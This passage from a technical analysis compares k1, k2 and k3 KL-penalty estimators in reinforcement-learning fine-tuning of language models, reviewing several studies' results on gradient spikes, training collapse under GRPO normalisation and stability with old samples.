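The experiments also do not show that k3's gradient was exploding. Moving from k3 as a loss to k1 in the reward changes the average gradient from that of forward KL to that of reverse KL. It also penalizes each token for the drift that follows it, which a per-token loss ignores. Either change could affect the scores even if no ratio was extreme.

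In a smaller experiment, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 updates at β = 0.1 with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the average gradient correct. This did better than k3 in the loss alone and had the best out-of-domain scores of any arrangement tested. k1 in the reward scored best in domain.

Using k3 in both places cancels the ratio in a token's own coefficient, but the coefficient still includes the k3 values of later tokens. If r had often reached extreme values, that run should have scored lower too. The lower scores of k3 as a loss therefore probably come from its average gradient, not rare spikes. Shah and colleagues did not test k2. Using it as a per-token loss would have helped identify the cause, because it has the right KL direction but still ignores later tokens.

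They also measured the forward KL and entropy of the trained models. Forward KL stayed lower with k3 as a loss, as the theory predicts, while k1 in the reward gave the policy lower entropy, meaning less varied output. They say neither measurement explains the difference in scores.

With fresh samples, the penalty mostly hurt performance. Lower values of β gave better scores, and among the runs that trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the one with no penalty did best.

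The results changed when the samples came from older versions of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, for up to 350 updates with β = 0.005. They let the policy lag by at most 5, 10 or 20 updates, a limit called the asynchrony level. Training was stable with k3 as a loss or k1 in the reward, but unstable with k1 as a loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. The same two arrangements were stable when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at an asynchrony level of 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher.

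### Sudoku with whole-output ratios

Ou and colleagues saw the failure the theory predicts when they compared the three estimators on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They trained diffusion language models with ESPO, which treats each output as a single action. Their standard settings for this task were up to 256 tokens per output, 96 outputs per batch and eight updates per batch.

With k3, the KL estimate and the gradient norm had rare, extreme spikes, and the reward stayed low. With k2, both curves were smooth and the model learned to solve the puzzles. With k1, the reward rose at first and then fell to zero, while the KL estimate dropped far below zero and the gradient kept growing. This fits the earlier result for reused samples, where minimising k1 as a loss lowers the probability of outputs the model has already generated.

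The trainer computes the ratio over the whole output, which explains k3's behaviour. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.02 per token over 500 tokens gives a coefficient of about −22,000 for k3 and −10 for k2. If the trainer applied k3 to each token instead, every coefficient would be about −0.02. The log-probabilities are also noisy, because each estimate uses only two random selections of hidden tokens.

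ESPO's formulas make the problem worse by giving the penalty more weight. They divide by the output's length in the importance weight but not in the penalty, which makes the reward's gradient up to 256 times smaller. The same β is therefore much stronger than in a method that divides both terms by the length. This is also true with k2, but the model still learned.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to k3, because the appendix that describes the spikes prints k3 with the ratio inverted. The gradient coefficient of that version is 1/r + 1, which becomes huge when the policy makes an output much more likely than the reference does. A model that is learning to solve Sudoku has to do that. If the code matched the appendix, the penalty would have worked against learning the task, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the correct k3. But Ou and colleagues trained with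 TRL, whose documentation has the correct formula, so the code was probably right.

The gradient can also spike during successful training. In one ESPO run with k2, the gradient norm jumped at around step 2,500, just as the reward rose sharply and the model moved away from the reference model. Ou and colleagues interpret this as the moment when the model learned the rules of Sudoku.

Their control experiment gives a very different picture of k2's value. They took diffu-GRPO, an earlier method with per-token ratios, and replaced its k3 penalty with k2. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved at three output lengths:

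| Method | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 16.2 | 6.0 |
| Per-token ratios, k3 | 26.7 | 24.1 | 15.9 |
| Per-token ratios, k2 | 26.3 | 23.1 | 18.8 |
| ESPO, k2 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 80.5 |

With per-token ratios, changing the estimator made almost no difference: the average was 22.2% with k3 and 22.7% with k2. k3 was slightly better at the two shorter lengths and k2 was better at the longest. The large improvement came from the rest of ESPO.

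This control doesn't prove that k2 and k3 are equally good with per-token ratios, because neither version learned much. At 128 tokens, both scored within two points of the untrained model. diffu-GRPO estimates each token's probability from the prompt alone, ignoring the rest of the output. In a separate test, Ou and colleagues found that this approximation also prevented learning with whole-output ratios. If poor probability estimates held both versions back, a better KL penalty could not have helped.

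### Far from the reference

In ordinary training, the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Tang and Munos instead started with two different models, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which served as the reference. The only objective was to reduce the reverse KL, using fresh samples from the small model.

With a per-token penalty, k2's gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 used as a loss reduced it only slightly. This is the clearest advantage for k2's gradient with per-token ratios in a language model.

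The experiment does not show which of k3's faults was responsible. k3 follows the gradient of the forward KL, while Tang and Munos measured the reverse KL. That difference alone should not have prevented k3 from reducing the reverse KL, because both divergences reach zero when the two models agree, and k3 did reduce it in their earlier test with 100 options. Noise probably contributed, because most of k3's gradient comes from tokens that the large model prefers but the small model rarely samples. On tokens that the small model overuses, k3's coefficient stays below 1, so it corrects the most common mistakes only weakly.

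k2's per-token gradient was not the best option here. The full gradient for whole outputs reduced the KL faster. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other samples made it faster still, and so did dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens.

### Why k1 in the reward sometimes collapses

k1 in the reward was the best arrangement in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but it collapsed in every run that *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports for it. That paper trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured the percentage of test problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The averages over its six benchmarks are:

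| Penalty | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| In the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| In the reward, before normalisation | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| Future KL, after normalisation | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

The likely cause is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four rewards alternate between 0.99999 and 1.00001. Normalisation turns these into advantages of −0.87 and +0.87, so a meaningless difference produces a full-sized training signal.

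A KL penalty in the reward constantly creates differences between the rewards in a group. When all the outputs are correct, or all are wrong, GRPO would normally get no training signal because the rewards are equal. With the penalty included, the rewards differ only by β times the differences in their log-ratios. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so the penalty has full strength even if β is tiny.

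Shah and colleagues avoided this because they used RLOO and, for the asynchronous runs, Dr. GRPO, neither of which divides by the standard deviation. The two studies also used different models and data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the normalisation. But the mechanism is simple enough that Verma's advice to put k1 in the reward is risky with GRPO, unless the trainer also removes the division or adds the penalty after it.

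The future-KL method takes the second route. The paper reports that replacing k1 with k3 on the 1.7B model made training worse, especially with the forward KL versions, but the final averages for reverse KL are almost the same, at 52.2 for k1 and 52.4 for k3. In the paper's formula, k3's coefficient is −log r for the token itself plus the k3 values of later tokens. Shah and colleagues' combination of reward and loss gives the same coefficient once the terms for earlier tokens drop out. Both studies therefore found that k3 can work well once its average gradient is right.

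### Why k3 is usually stable

The best policy under a k3 loss offers a simple reason for the many stable runs. For a single choice, that policy satisfies βr = c − R(y). Averaging both sides over the policy's samples, where r has a mean of 1, gives c = β + E[R], and therefore

β(1 − r) = R(y) − E[R]

At the optimum, the penalty's push on a sampled output cancels the output's advantage. An output with an advantage of −1 has a ratio r of 3 at β = 0.5 and 201 at β = 0.005, but the penalty's push on it has a size of 1 in both cases. A large β does not cause an explosion here, because it limits how much r grows.

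An explosion can occur only if the policy is far from this balance or the measured ratio is distorted. In the imitation experiment, the policy started far from the balance, which is at r = 1 when there is no reward. In the Sudoku experiment, small differences compounded over the whole output and noise distorted the ratio. Ordinary GRPO starts from the reference and applies the penalty to each token, so a run can stay near the balance for a long time. This argument covers only a single choice and average gradients, so it explains why stability is common but does not guarantee it.

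Old samples could also upset the balance, because a token's probability can fall well below the balance point before the trainer gets a fresh sample. Shah and colleagues found no such failure, but they tested old samples at a β that makes k3 relatively harmless. At β = 0.005, a token needs a ratio of about 200,000 to count as much as 1,000 ordinary tokens. If its reference probability is 0.1, its probability under the policy must fall to 0.0000005. At β = 0.5, it needs a ratio of only about 2,000, or a fall to 0.00005. None of these studies tested per-token k3 with both a large β and very old samples.

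Few of the possible explanations have had a clean test:

| Possible explanation | Closest test | Did the test isolate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of β | Shah and colleagues varied it from 0.05 to 1 | Yes, for fresh samples |
| Age of the samples | Shah and colleagues varied the asynchrony level from 5 to 20 | Yes, at β = 0.005 |
| Token or whole-output ratios | Ou and colleagues ran k2 and k3 with each | No, the probability estimates also changed |
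| Distance from the reference | Tang and Munos trained near it and far from it | No, the task and reward also changed |
| Clamps on k3 | None | No |
| Gradient clipping | None | No |

The last two could hide the instability. Shah and colleagues used the library verl for fresh samples and Prime-RL for old ones, and libraries often contain clamps that papers do not mention. A run with a tight clamp could be stable because the clamp removed the unstable part of k3.

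On Sudoku, Ou and colleagues clipped the gradient to a maximum length of 0.2, but the model trained with k3 still failed to learn. This is consistent with the earlier calculation of how clipping affects a spike. They did not repeat the k3 run without clipping, so the experiment cannot show whether clipping helped.

A direct test would keep GRPO's per-token penalty and turn off every clamp. It would tune β separately for k2 and k3 until both runs had the same average KL, vary the age of the samples, and record the largest ratio and the gradient norm for each batch. None of these studies reports the largest ratio, so we cannot tell from their stable runs whether k3 remains stable on rare tokens or whether such tokens hardly ever appeared.
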